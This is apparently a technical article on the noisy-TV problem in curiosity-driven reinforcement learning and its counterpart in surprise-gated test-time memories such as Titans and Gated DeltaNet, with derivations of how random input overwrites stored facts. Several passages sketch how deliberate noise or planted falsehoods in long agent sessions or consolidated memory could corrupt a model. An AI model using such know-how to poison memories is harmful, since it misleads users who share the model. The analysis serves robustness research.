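# Noisy-TV failures in surprise-gated memory for test-time learning models

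## The noisy-TV problem in curiosity-driven learning

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of learning systems that treat prediction error as a sign of something worth learning. Such a system can get stuck on input it will never learn to predict, and the standard example is a television showing static. The problem comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have known about it since at least 1991. It is now relevant to language models too, because some of them keep learning while they run by updating a test-time memory (weights or other state) from the text they read. In several designs, of which Titans is the best known, the memory updates most strongly on the input it predicted worst.

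Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for picking actions, to increase the total reward. This works well when rewards are frequent but badly when they are rare. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, compare learning from rare rewards to looking for cheese in a huge, unfamiliar supermarket. Until a shopper finds the cheese, they get no feedback on whether they are walking in the right direction or in circles.

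### Curiosity as a bonus for prediction error

Curiosity methods fill that gap with a reward the agent computes for itself. Alongside its policy, the agent trains a world model that predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. The curiosity reward grows with the prediction error, and the policy is trained to maximise the sum of this reward and any reward from the environment.

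Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, dates his first version of curiosity-driven learning to 1990. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) describes the cycle he hoped for. The agent earns reward for provoking situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its predictions improve and the reward disappears, which he called boredom. The agent then moves on to something it cannot predict yet. The scheme depends on training reducing the error, because otherwise the agent does not move on.

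The modern form comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. If the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, the bonus is

r = (η/2) · ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ is a network that turns a raw image into a shorter list of features, f is the world model's prediction of the next features, and η is a constant that sets the scale. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) starts from a slightly different quantity, the surprisal −log p(φ(s′) | s, a), which is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. If the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, surprisal is the squared error up to a scale factor and an added constant.

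This works surprisingly well as a way of exploring. Burda's group ran agents on the bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no access to the score. With one choice of features, the agents still collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Their Super Mario agent found 11 levels. Game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go, so the hard-to-predict direction is often the right one.

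### Why the bonus never fades on random input

A prediction can be wrong for different reasons, but the reason doesn't affect the bonus. The two reasons that matter most here are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not having learned enough, and more data removes it. An agent that opens a door for the first time predicts the room behind it badly, but after twenty visits it predicts the room well. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the world, which no amount of data removes. A fair coin is as unpredictable on the millionth toss as on the first. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) define the noisy-TV problem as what happens when the agent's reward treats aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic.

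The arithmetic is short. Write x for the next observation, μ for its true average given the current state and action, and f for the model's prediction. The expected squared error then splits in two:

E‖x − f‖² = ‖f − μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖²

Learning moves f towards μ, so the first term shrinks to zero. The second term does not contain f, so training cannot change it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, call this remainder the irreducible noise floor. For a fair coin whose sides the agent sees as 0 and 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every toss. In a deterministic corridor, the curiosity reward eventually falls to zero.

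Surprisal behaves the same way. Burda's group point out that even with a perfect model, the agent's average reward equals the entropy of the next observation, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. Suppose a television has eight channels and a button that picks one at random. A model that has learned everything about the television gives each channel a probability of 1/8, and each press still produces 3 bits of surprisal. As Savinov and Lillicrap also stress, having seen every show on every channel makes no difference, because the agent still can't predict which channel will come next.

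Schmidhuber had identified the flaw by 1991. He wrote that in a partly random world, the controller will focus on the inherently unpredictable parts and collect reward there, even though the model can't be expected to improve. His later review gives an example in which red boxes each hold a new but learnable pattern and blue boxes hold white noise. A sensible learner opens the red boxes, but one rewarded for raw prediction error has no reason to stop opening the blue ones.

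What counts as noise depends partly on the learner, so input does not have to be random to cause the problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list two sources of prediction error besides missing data and chance: a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. Either can keep the error high on input that a better learner could predict. Savinov and Lillicrap saw this in a 3D maze where agents had to find a valuable item and each carried a laser-like gadget that was useless for the task. The surprise-driven agent spent its time marking walls with the gadget because the visual effect was too complicated for its world model to predict.

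*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that, for at least one simple machine, neither a more patient agent nor a better training algorithm would solve the noisy-TV problem. The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can press a button that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then stays dark. If the agent skips the button, the display keeps running and shows digits and colours drawn from probabilities the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from it. The policies with the highest total surprisal reward are exactly those that skip the button, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, that is, however much weight the agent puts on later rewards. Because these policies are optimal under the reward, the fault lies in the reward, and better training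 would not fix it.

### The television in the maze

The noisy TV was a thought experiment for a long time. Burda's group had not seen the effect in any of their games, so they built an environment to produce it.

The experiment used a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent trained on that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial, while an agent with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel.

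The researchers reported that the television "drastically slows down learning" for both kinds of features they tried. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, said in Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that the agent found the television and started flipping channels, and left only when its surroundings offered something more interesting than the next channel.

The headline, like Savinov and Lillicrap's picture of an agent that stays in front of the television forever, overstates the experiment's result. Given enough time, some of the agents learned to reach the goal consistently. The group measured a long delay in an environment it had designed to cause one, and the study's curves generally average only three runs. Still, Edwards's description fits the arithmetic well. The television competes with the rest of the maze for the agent's time. Unexplored rooms may give more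 reward at first, but their reward shrinks with each visit, while the television's stays the same. The television therefore becomes relatively more attractive as the agent learns the maze, unless the reward at the goal outweighs it first.

### Noise that is present and noise the agent triggers

Hou and colleagues distinguish between a television that is simply on and one that the agent controls with a remote. One well-known defence handles only the first case.

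That defence is the feature network φ in Pathak's formula. Pathak and colleagues sort everything that can change an agent's view into three groups: things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it neither controls nor is affected by. Leaves moving in the wind belong to the last group. A world model that predicts pixels will never predict the leaves correctly, so the agent will keep earning a bonus for watching them. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained φ to infer, from two successive views, which action the agent took between them. The leaves don't help with this task, so nothing in the training pushes φ to encode them, and errors about the leaves no longer enter the bonus.

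In one experiment, white noise replaced 40% of the agent's view in a first-person maze game. The agent with learned features got a perfect score. An agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise.

This defence fails when the agent has a remote control. *Large-Scale Study* included the same action-based features in its television test, and agents using them also learned more slowly. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) concludes more generally that the method is vulnerable whenever the noise depends on the agent's actions. If the picture has just changed, the agent almost certainly pressed the button, so the features retain the picture because it helps identify the action. The new channel is still random, so the agent again earns a bonus for changing it.

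Triggered noise also occurs in environments without a TV. Researchers often test Atari agents with "sticky" controls, which sometimes repeat the previous action in place of the new one, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* notes that sticky controls make the passage from one room to the next unpredictable, even in a game that is otherwise almost fully deterministic.

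### The failure in later agents

The same OpenAI post introduced random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network rather than what happens next. This target is deterministic, and the post called the method "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

A test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this claim was too strong. The test used a four-room maze with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent's observation included an extra coordinate, which was a fresh random number at every step in the bottom-left room and zero everywhere else. The agent could not influence the number, so the noise was simply present, although the agent could choose how long to stay in the room.

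The experiment compared two agents. The first was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, using a reward for reaching the goal plus an RND bonus. The second was goal-conditioned and had no curiosity bonus. It received a description of the one state it had to reach, learned which states tend to lead to which, and headed for whatever looked most like the goal. Coverage in the table is the share of all distinguishable grid cells that the agent visited.

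| Agent | Success without noise | Drop in success with noise | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with RND | 90% | about 11% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Goal-conditioned | 98% | about 8% | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The agent with the RND bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. High coverage is a bad sign here because the random coordinate inflates the maze's 121 cells to 371 by splitting each place in the noisy room into many. Covering 91% of the 371 means visiting about 338 cells, so at least 217 of them were places the agent had already been, with a different random number attached.

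The success rates are much weaker evidence, since both agents lost about the same amount and still reached the goal most of the time. The time ratio also compares two quite different algorithms rather than one algorithm with and without noise, so the bonus may not explain all of the gap. And because RND rewards novelty, this failure is related to the original one but not identical. Each noisy observation is learnable, but there are a great many of them and most look new. Viteri and colleagues show that in the alarm machine, too, a bonus for rarely seen observations favours the random display once the agent's total covers 64 steps or more.

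Despite the best-known fix, Hou and colleagues still described robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem in 2025. They argue that agents given bonuses based on uncertainty estimates eventually move away from the noise, but only after wasting many samples on it.

Proposed remedies for the noisy-TV problem include rewarding reductions in prediction error, subtracting an estimate of the noise, changing what the model predicts, and rewarding only what proves useful. Robust statistics adds ways to limit how much a single input counts, and computer security adds ways to check and undo updates.

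A test-time memory that writes in proportion to its prediction error relies on the same signal as the agent in the maze. It has no policy with which to seek out noise, but it must process any noise in the text it is given, whether accidental or deliberate. The memory may therefore fail in the same way, filling up with content it can never learn to predict.

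## How a test-time memory writes what surprises it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which keep a record of every token and use an operation called attention to compare each new token with all the earlier ones. Recall is accurate, but doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A test-time memory has a fixed size, so it can't hold everything and needs a rule for what to write.

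*Titans* (2025), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google Research, bases its rule on the observation from human psychology that people tend to remember events that violate their expectations.

### The Titans update

The memory, M, is a small neural network inside the larger model. Its weights, called fast weights, change while the model reads. The model's other weights, called slow weights, stay fixed after training.

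Suppose the memory receives the vector x_t for token number t. Two sets of slow weights, W_K and W_V, turn this vector into a key and a value:

k_t = x_t W_K and v_t = x_t W_V

The key works like the label on a drawer, and the value is what the drawer should contain. Given the key, the memory should return the value. The associative loss measures how far off it is:

ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t) = ‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

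Next comes the gradient of this loss, written ∇ℓ. It gives the direction in which a change to the memory's weights would increase the loss fastest, and its size gives the steepness. A step in the opposite direction makes the memory better at returning this value for this key. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the "momentary surprise". (They describe it as a gradient with respect to the input, but the update needs the gradient with respect to the memory's weights, since those are what it changes.) Two equations then produce the new memory:

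S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t

- S_t is the total change that the model adds to the memory at token t.
- θ_t is the step size, which sets how strongly the current token's gradient counts.
- S_{t−1} is the change from the previous step, or "past surprise". The number η_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it carries over. Engineers call this kind of carry-over momentum.
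- α_t is the forget gate, also between 0 and 1. At 0 the memory keeps all its old content, and at 1 it loses everything.

To read from the memory, the model turns x_t into a third vector, the query q_t = x_t W_Q, and takes M(q_t) as the answer. Reading doesn't change the weights.

The inner loop updates M while the model reads. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets W_K, W_V, W_Q and the slow weights used to calculate η_t, θ_t and α_t for each token.

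A memory with two weights can illustrate one update. Let M = (1, 0), so that it returns 1·k₁ + 0·k₂ for a key (k₁, k₂) and has learned to return 1 for the key (1, 0). The next token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 1.6. The previous change was S = (0.1, 0), and the settings are η = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The loss is multiplied by ½, as in the Titans appendix, which simplifies the arithmetic and has the same effect as halving θ.

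1. The memory returns 0.6, so the error is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.
2. The gradient is the error times the key: (−0.6, −0.8).
3. The change is 0.5 × (0.1, 0) − 0.5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (0.35, 0.4).
4. The new memory is 0.9 × (1, 0) + (0.35, 0.4) = (1.25, 0.4).

The memory now returns 1.07 for the new key, which cuts the error from 1 to 0.53. But it returns 1.25 for the old key, where it used to return the correct value of 1. Because the two keys overlap, writing the new association disturbed the old one.

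### What counts as surprise

Surprise in Titans is based on an associative loss, which measures only whether the memory can match a key to a value from the same token. This differs from surprisal, which measures how unlikely the next token was. A familiar word at an unpredictable moment has high surprisal, but its associative error can be small if the memory already holds its key and value.

*Titans + MIRAS* (2025), a post for general readers by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, gives the example of a memory that is summarising a financial report when a picture of a banana peel arrives. The gradient is large, which the post takes as a sign that the input is "important or anomalous" and deserves priority in storage. The banana peel is anomalous, but a large gradient can't show whether it is important. Curiosity research also treated surprise as a sign of importance.

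Momentum makes the effect of a surprising token last longer. Behrouz and colleagues added it to help the memory remember a whole episode, because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising steps and the memory might then miss important text that follows. But the carried-over term η_t S_{t−1} contains only the keys and errors of earlier tokens, so it strengthens earlier writes and stores nothing about the current token. If η is constant and nothing is forgotten, the total effect of one write grows by a factor of 1 + η + η² + … = 1/(1 − η), which is 2 at η = 0.5 and 10 at η = 0.9. The model can stop this by setting η_t near zero, and Behrouz and colleagues expect it to do so when the context changes.

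In the equation above, the forget gate α_t scales down the whole memory, so useful content and junk shrink by the same proportion. With α_t fixed at 0.01, a stored item loses half its strength in 69 tokens.

Momentum and forgetting both help on ordinary benchmarks. The memory module without attention scored 92.68% on a long-text recall test. Its score fell to 87.12% without momentum and 85.60% without forgetting. Replacing the multi-layer memory with a single matrix reduced it to 85.34%.

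### The delta rule

That single-matrix memory is the plain case, and researchers have used it for much longer. If M is a matrix and both η_t and α_t are zero, the Titans equations reduce to

M_t = M_{t−1} − θ_t (M_{t−1}k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

This is the delta rule, with keys and values now written as columns. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, likewise write it as one gradient step on the associative loss. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, and multiplying it by k_tᵀ applies the correction to the value stored for k_t.

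Titans scales its keys to length 1. With such keys, the rule changes the memory's output for k_t to (1 − θ_t) times the old output plus θ_t times the new value. A step size of 1 replaces the old output completely, and 0.1 replaces a tenth of it. The size of the write is exactly θ_t times the size of the error. In a memory with several layers, the size of the write depends less directly on the size of the error, because the gradient also depends on the other weights it passes through.

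DeltaNet is a language-model layer built on this rule, and Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate. Linear attention, an older design, stores keys and values in a matrix even if they are already there. The table compares what happens when the same key and value arrive again after the memory has stored them perfectly.

| Memory | What it adds for a token | What it adds if the pair is already stored |
|---|---|---|
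| Linear attention | v kᵀ | The full amount again |
| DeltaNet | θ (v − Mk) kᵀ | Nothing |
| Gated DeltaNet | The same, after shrinking M | Only enough to repair part of the shrinkage |
| Titans | A gradient step plus momentum, after shrinking M | Only leftover momentum |

Surprise-gating therefore comes from the choice of loss, and not every memory that learns at test time has it. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model that reconstructs moving 3D scenes from images. Its fast weights are updated to reduce a different loss, −M(k)ᵀv, which rewards outputs that point in the same direction as the value. For a single-matrix memory, the resulting write is v kᵀ, as in linear attention, and it stays the same size each time the same key-value pair recurs. The noisy-TV argument depends on writes growing with error, so it doesn't apply to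 such a memory in the same form.

### Updates in chunks

Updating a network after every token is slow, because modern chips are fast only when they do many calculations at once. Titans therefore divides the text into chunks of b tokens. Within a chunk, it computes every gradient from the weights at the chunk's start:

M_t = β_t M_0 − Σ θ_i (β_t/β_i) ∇ℓ(M_0; x_i)

The sum runs over the tokens read so far in the chunk, M_0 is the memory at the start of the chunk, and β_i is the product of the factors (1 − α) up to token i. This version leaves out momentum, which Titans adds in a separate pass. Ma and colleagues use the same approach with a learned step size for each token, and describe chunks of thousands of tokens.

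Because of this shortcut, the memory doesn't learn within a chunk, so a line that occurs thirty times in it is as surprising the thirtieth time as the first. A single-matrix memory with a step size of 0.1 and no forgetting or momentum would have about 4% of its original error on that line left after thirty repetitions if it updated after every token. If it instead updated once for the whole chunk, it would add thirty corrections of the original size, overshoot, and end up with an error twice as large as the original, in the opposite direction. Training uses the same shortcut, so the learned step sizes should suit the amount of repetition in ordinary text, but not necessarily extreme repetition.

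Gated DeltaNet doesn't have this problem. Its update is linear, so the calculation can be rearranged to process a chunk in parallel and still give the same result as processing one token at a time.

### Three meanings of gating

A write gate is whatever determines how strongly an input changes the memory. Researchers use "gating" for at least three mechanisms, which respond differently to noise.

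**Scaling by the error** comes from the gradient itself. It has no cut-off, so predictable tokens still produce small writes, and it has no upper limit. If the value in the worked example had been 10.6 instead of 1.6, the error and the new write would both have been ten times as large. The old key, which should return 1, would then return 3.95.

**A hard threshold** either admits an input or excludes it. SR-TTT flags tokens whose loss is above a chosen percentile. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu et al., 2025) selects whole inputs with high perplexity and trains a small set of added weights on them. Perplexity rises with the average surprisal per token. A percentile threshold over recent text admits the same share of tokens whatever the text contains. At the 95th percentile, it admits one token in twenty, even if the whole passage is random characters.

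**Learned gates** are the numbers θ_t, η_t and α_t, which the model calculates from the current token's vector x_t without using the error. The write is the step size times the gradient, so a model that has learned to recognise random characters could protect its memory by giving them a step size near zero, however large the error. But it can learn this only if its training data includes such input and ignoring the input improves its training score.

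The usual training loss may do little to train a memory to retain facts. Kim and Kothari point out that predicting the next token doesn't explicitly require a fact to survive many later updates. They trained existing models further on event descriptions from a text-based game, and asked about a fact only after at least 4,096 more tokens and 16 further changes to the game's state. Training on the questions changed only the slow weights, and the update rule stayed the same.

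On BABILong, which hides the facts needed for a question in long irrelevant text, a model with multi-layer fast weights scored 31.08%, up from 25.60% for the same model trained on the events alone. A DeltaNet model rose from 21.16% to 22.48%, but the 95% range for that gain, −0.16 to 2.84 points, includes zero. DeltaNet's gain was clearer on a test of finding a single hidden item, at 3.27 points. Kim and Kothari acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the delay. Still, the results suggest that slow weights influence what a memory keeps, and that ordinary training doesn't make full use of them.

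### What reaches the memory in each Titans variant

Titans comes in three variants, which combine the memory with attention in different ways.

In *memory as a context*, the model splits the text into segments. For each segment, it retrieves related old content from the memory and places it in front of the segment, along with fixed vectors learned in training. Attention then processes the whole sequence, and the memory learns from attention's output. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this helps the memory store only useful information. Attention could well filter out some noise, although it isn't specifically trained to. What the memory returns for one segment also becomes part of the material for the next write, so a bad write can influence later ones.

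In *memory as a gate*, the memory learns directly from the layer's input, in parallel with attention, and the model then combines their outputs. In *memory as a layer*, the input goes through the memory first, and attention receives only the memory's output. Neither arrangement puts attention before the memory within a layer, but in every layer after the first, the input has already passed through attention in earlier layers.

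The benchmark differences are small. Memory as a context scored 97.95% on the long-text recall test, memory as a layer 96.91% and memory as a gate 96.70%. Memory as a gate predicted ordinary text best. These scores don't establish how well attention filters noise.

### Surprise over a window

One token can be a poor unit of surprise. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, object that most test-time memories optimise for the latest token alone and so memorise individual tokens without their context. They replace the loss on one token with a weighted loss over the last c tokens:

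Σ γ_i ‖M(k_i) − v_i‖², for i from t − c + 1 to t

With c = 1, this loss yields the delta rule. Each weight γ_i lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input, so the model can learn to drop a token from the window.

A random token supplies only one of the c terms in the window's sum, but it stays in the window for c steps, so the memory trains on it c times. Averaged over those steps, the window doesn't dilute the token, so any protection has to come from the model learning to give it a low γ_i.

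ATLAS also changes the size of each write by using the Muon optimiser, which rescales an update so that its independent directions have roughly equal strength. A very large error can then dominate the direction of a write without making the write correspondingly large. But a small error can also produce a full-sized step unless the learned step size shrinks it. This weakens the link between surprise and write strength that defines Titans.

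ATLAS also increases the memory's capacity. A matrix memory whose keys contain d numbers can store at most on the order of d key-value pairs with independent keys. ATLAS raises this limit to the order of d^p by expanding each key with products of its entries, up to degree p.

### Which models use these memories

Widely available models already use delta-rule memories. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, released the following month, uses a refined version of Gated DeltaNet in the same proportion.

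Alibaba has kept the design in a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which its Qwen Team describes in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The model has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in lookup tables. According to *Millie 2* (2026), a project to run it on phones, its 48 layers are arranged in twelve groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Each Gated DeltaNet layer updates a fixed-size state with every token.

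The model is a preview of the architecture planned for Qwen4 (Constantin, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, 2026). The weights of one Qwen4 model are now also public (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 4 December 2026). That model combines "linear and sparse attention". The term "linear attention" can cover delta-rule layers, so given the preview, Qwen4 very probably uses Gated DeltaNet.

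Titans still seems to be at the research stage. Google's December 2025 post names no product that uses it, and the language models trained for the Titans paper had at most 760 million parameters. Companies often keep their closed models' architectures secret, so similar memories could be in use without outsiders knowing.

The models people can download today thus use the simpler memory, a matrix updated in proportion to its error on the current token, without Titans' momentum or multiple layers. They also have attention layers as a backup. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, these layers keep a separate key and value for every token and select which ones to use, so the model may still retrieve the original fact if noise damages the Gated DeltaNet state.

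### How long a write lasts

The harm from a bad write depends a great deal on how long it lasts and who shares the memory.

| A write lasts for | Where the model keeps it | Who a bad write can affect |
|---|---|---|
| One text | Fast weights that the model clears afterwards | The person using the model on that text |
| One user | Fast weights or added weights saved for that user | The same person in later sessions |
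| All users | Weights shared between users | Everyone who uses the updated model |

Titans, ATLAS and the delta-rule models normally belong in the first row. *ATLAS* notes that typically nothing learned carries over once the memory is cleared, so it prefers the term "test time memorization" to "test time training". The "permanent storage" in Google's banana-peel example lasts only until the memory is cleared.

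But a single text can be very long. Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts more than a million tokens and is designed for long agent tasks, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Such a session can include web pages and files from many sources, all passing through the same memory. A write near the beginning could affect hours of later work.

A company could make the same memory last longer by saving its state when a session ends and loading it for the next. Hu and colleagues' method is already closer to lasting storage because it trains added weights that a company can keep. A bad update then reaches everyone who shares those weights, which could be one user or all of them.

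Google researchers are working on making a model's updates last. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) address the problem that a model loses what it learned from a text when the session ends. They propose that a model alternate between an active phase, in which it takes in new information, and a "sleep" phase with little or no input. A Google Research post from October 2026, *The sleep framework*, presents the idea as a way for models to keep integrating new facts after release.

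The design arranges the model's memory in a series of blocks that update at different rates, from fast and short-lived to slow and stable. Sleep has two stages. In the first, memory consolidation, the model activates unused parameters in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. In the second, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material and trains on it with reinforcement learning, without human supervision.

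This would move writes out of the first row of the table. It also makes the contents of the fast memory when consolidation begins much more important, because lasting weights are formed from them. Consolidation might lose random details, since it is meant to extract more abstract knowledge. But dreaming concentrates on recently added knowledge, so if noise or a planted falsehood survives consolidation, the model may then train on it.

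## What unpredictable input does to the memory

The agent in the maze kept collecting reward from the television because training couldn't reduce its prediction error below a certain level. Whether a test-time memory has such a minimum error depends on what it predicts. Nothing can predict the next token of a random string, but many of these memories have the easier task of matching a key to a value from the same token.

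### Which losses have a noise floor

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes a language model whose inner loop keeps training part of the last quarter of its layers on the ordinary next-token loss as the model reads. If the text turns into random lowercase letters, one per token, the best possible prediction gives each letter a probability of 1/26, which leaves 4.7 bits of surprisal per letter however long the string runs.

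The writes don't shrink to zero either. The gradient depends on the gap between the predicted probabilities and the letter that appeared. Even with the best prediction, that gap is 25/26 for the letter that appeared and −1/26 for each of the other 25. The gaps average to zero over many letters, so the model has nothing left to learn, but no single gap is zero. Each letter still changes the weights by about as much as the one before, in a random direction, so the noisy-TV analogy is exact for this kind of memory.

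Averaging gradients over many tokens weakens the effect. Tandon and colleagues take one step per batch of about 1,000 tokens, using the average gradient, and the average of 1,000 independent random pushes is about 32 times smaller than a typical single push. They introduced the batches for speed and because steps based on one token "can easily lead to gradient explosion by chance".

The associative loss in Titans and DeltaNet works differently. The key and the value both come from the same vector, as k = xW_K and v = xW_V. If W_K is invertible, so that no two vectors share a key, the key determines x and therefore the value:

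v = k W_K⁻¹ W_V

A memory equal to the fixed matrix W_K⁻¹W_V would return the right value for every token in every text, so even random characters would cause no error.

Such a memory would also be useless, because it would hold the same matrix whatever the model had read. A memory can store something about a text only if the values contain information the keys lack, or if the relation between keys and values is too complicated for the memory to represent fully. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately use keys with fewer numbers than the token's vector, so the keys lack some of its information. In the layers they plotted, one gradient step lowered the loss but could not bring it to zero.

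In Titans, W_K is square, so its shape alone doesn't discard anything. But Behrouz and colleagues list three further operations that do:

- They pass keys and values through an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies each number z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Different negative numbers can give the same result. For instance, −1 and −1.6 both become about −0.27.
- They rescale keys to length 1 but leave values as they are. Two tokens whose keys differ only in length end up with the same key and can still have different values.
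- They add a convolution after each projection, which blends each number in a key or value with the same number from neighbouring tokens.

The convolution probably matters most for random text. It makes the key and the value different mixtures of several neighbouring tokens. The key has too few dimensions to identify every token in its mixture, so part of the value depends on tokens that can't be recovered from the key. In ordinary prose those tokens are partly predictable from each other, but in a random string they aren't, so the value varies at random even when the key stays the same. Titans therefore has a noise floor too, though probably a lower one than next-token prediction has.

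How much lower is unknown. *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the model with no public code to work from and found several design details unspecified.

Some newer memories take the value from the next token, which brings back the full unpredictability of text. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *In-Place Test-Time Training* because they doubt that storing the current token helps much with predicting the next one. But they write the value times the key to memory, without an error term, so an unpredictable token gets no extra weight.

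Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, also leave out the error during training, but they restore it when the model answers a prompt. At that point they fit the memory to as many as 8,192 tokens at once by regression. If a prompt has fewer tokens than the key has numbers, the regression has enough freedom to reproduce random targets almost exactly, and only a penalty on large changes holds it back. (They restore the original weights after each answer, so the damage doesn't last.)

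| Memory | What it predicts | Can random text keep the error high? | Does the write grow with the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | The next token | Yes | Yes |
| Ouyang and colleagues, when answering | The model's state at the next token | Yes | Yes |
| Feng and colleagues | A value that includes the next token | Yes | No |
| Titans | A value from the same token and its neighbours | Partly | Yes |
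| A memory whose keys fully determine the values | A value from the same token | Only if the relation is too complex for the memory | Yes |

In the last row, the harm is competition for capacity. Chen (2026) warns in *Mela* that a memory trained to reproduce its raw input may use much of its capacity on "redundant or noisy contexts", and prefers the associative loss. Keys still compete under that loss. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to each other, so a thousand unfamiliar keys have to overlap. The random coordinate in the four-room maze caused the same kind of overload.

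### How much noise erases

A simple case shows how large the damage can be. The memory is a single matrix M, with keys k of length 1, no momentum and no forgetting. The loss is half the associative loss, ½‖Mk − v‖², which *Exact Flow Linear Attention* (Lei, Zhang and Poria, 2025) also uses to derive the delta rule. The results are derived, not measured on a trained model.

Each write keeps a share 1 − θ of the old output for its key and adds θ times the new value, a form of the rule that the appendix of *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) also gives. Now suppose the memory holds a fact u under some key, and n noisy tokens then arrive with that same key. Their values e₁, …, e_n are independent, average zero and have variance σ². Applying the rule n times gives

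output = (1 − θ)ⁿ u + θ Σ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ e_i

The first term is what remains of the fact. With θ = 0.1, about half of it remains after seven noisy tokens and 12% after 20.

The second term is noise that the memory has stored in the fact's place. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) shows that, on clean data, each write removes a fraction θ(2 − θ) of the squared error along its key. On noisy data, each write also adds new variance of θ²σ². The stored noise stops growing when the two amounts match:

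θ(2 − θ) × variance = θ²σ², so variance = θσ²/(2 − θ)

With θ = 0.1 this is 0.053σ², a typical error of 0.23σ. If the fact's value was about as large as the input noise, the noise in memory is larger than what is left of the fact from the fifteenth noisy token on.

The surprise also does not fade. The expected squared error on the next noisy token is the token's variance plus the variance stored in the memory, or 2σ²/(2 − θ). At θ = 0.1 that is 1.05σ², slightly more than the σ² expected if the memory always returned zero. The memory therefore keeps writing at full strength without learning anything.

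With a smaller step of θ = 0.01, 82% of the fact would survive 20 noisy tokens, but the memory would store only 1% of a new fact the first time it appears. Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016) describe the general trade-off in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*. A constant step size lets a learner keep adapting to change, but it leaves a permanent error that grows with the step. Steadily shrinking the step would remove that error, but the learner would gradually stop adapting.

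### How the damage spreads

Noise written under one key can also alter facts stored under other keys. When a write changes the output for one key, it changes the output for every other key by the same amount times the cosine between the two keys, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a fact's key has a cosine of 0.5 with the noisy key, its output changes by half as much. Lei and colleagues likewise note that a write leaves the memory unchanged in directions perpendicular to its key.

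If the noisy keys point in random directions, the squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the number of entries in a key. After n random tokens, a fact then keeps (1 − θ/d)ⁿ of its strength on average. With d = 128 and θ = 0.1, a thousand random tokens leave 46%, whereas noise on the fact's own key did more harm in just 20 tokens. The stored noise eventually reaches the same variance in both cases, θσ²/(2 − θ), but takes roughly d times as long with random keys.

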